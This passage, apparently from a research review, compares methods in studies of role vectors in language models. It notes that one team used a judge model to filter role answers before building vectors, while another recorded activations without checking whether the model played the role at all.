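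Sampedro Mazon and colleagues have some of the best evidence that an intervention can target one occupation and not another, though that evidence applies only to adding a vector. They also took a precaution that would improve the ablation experiments: before using an answer to build a role vector, they had a judge model grade from 0 to 3 how well it expressed the role, and they discarded answers that scored too low or were incoherent. Liang and colleagues recorded activity under each role prompt without checking whether the model was playing the role. If a model largely ignores the word "resident", the units that change most under that prompt will have little to do with residents, and even a perfectly controlled ablation of them won't reveal how the model plays a resident.
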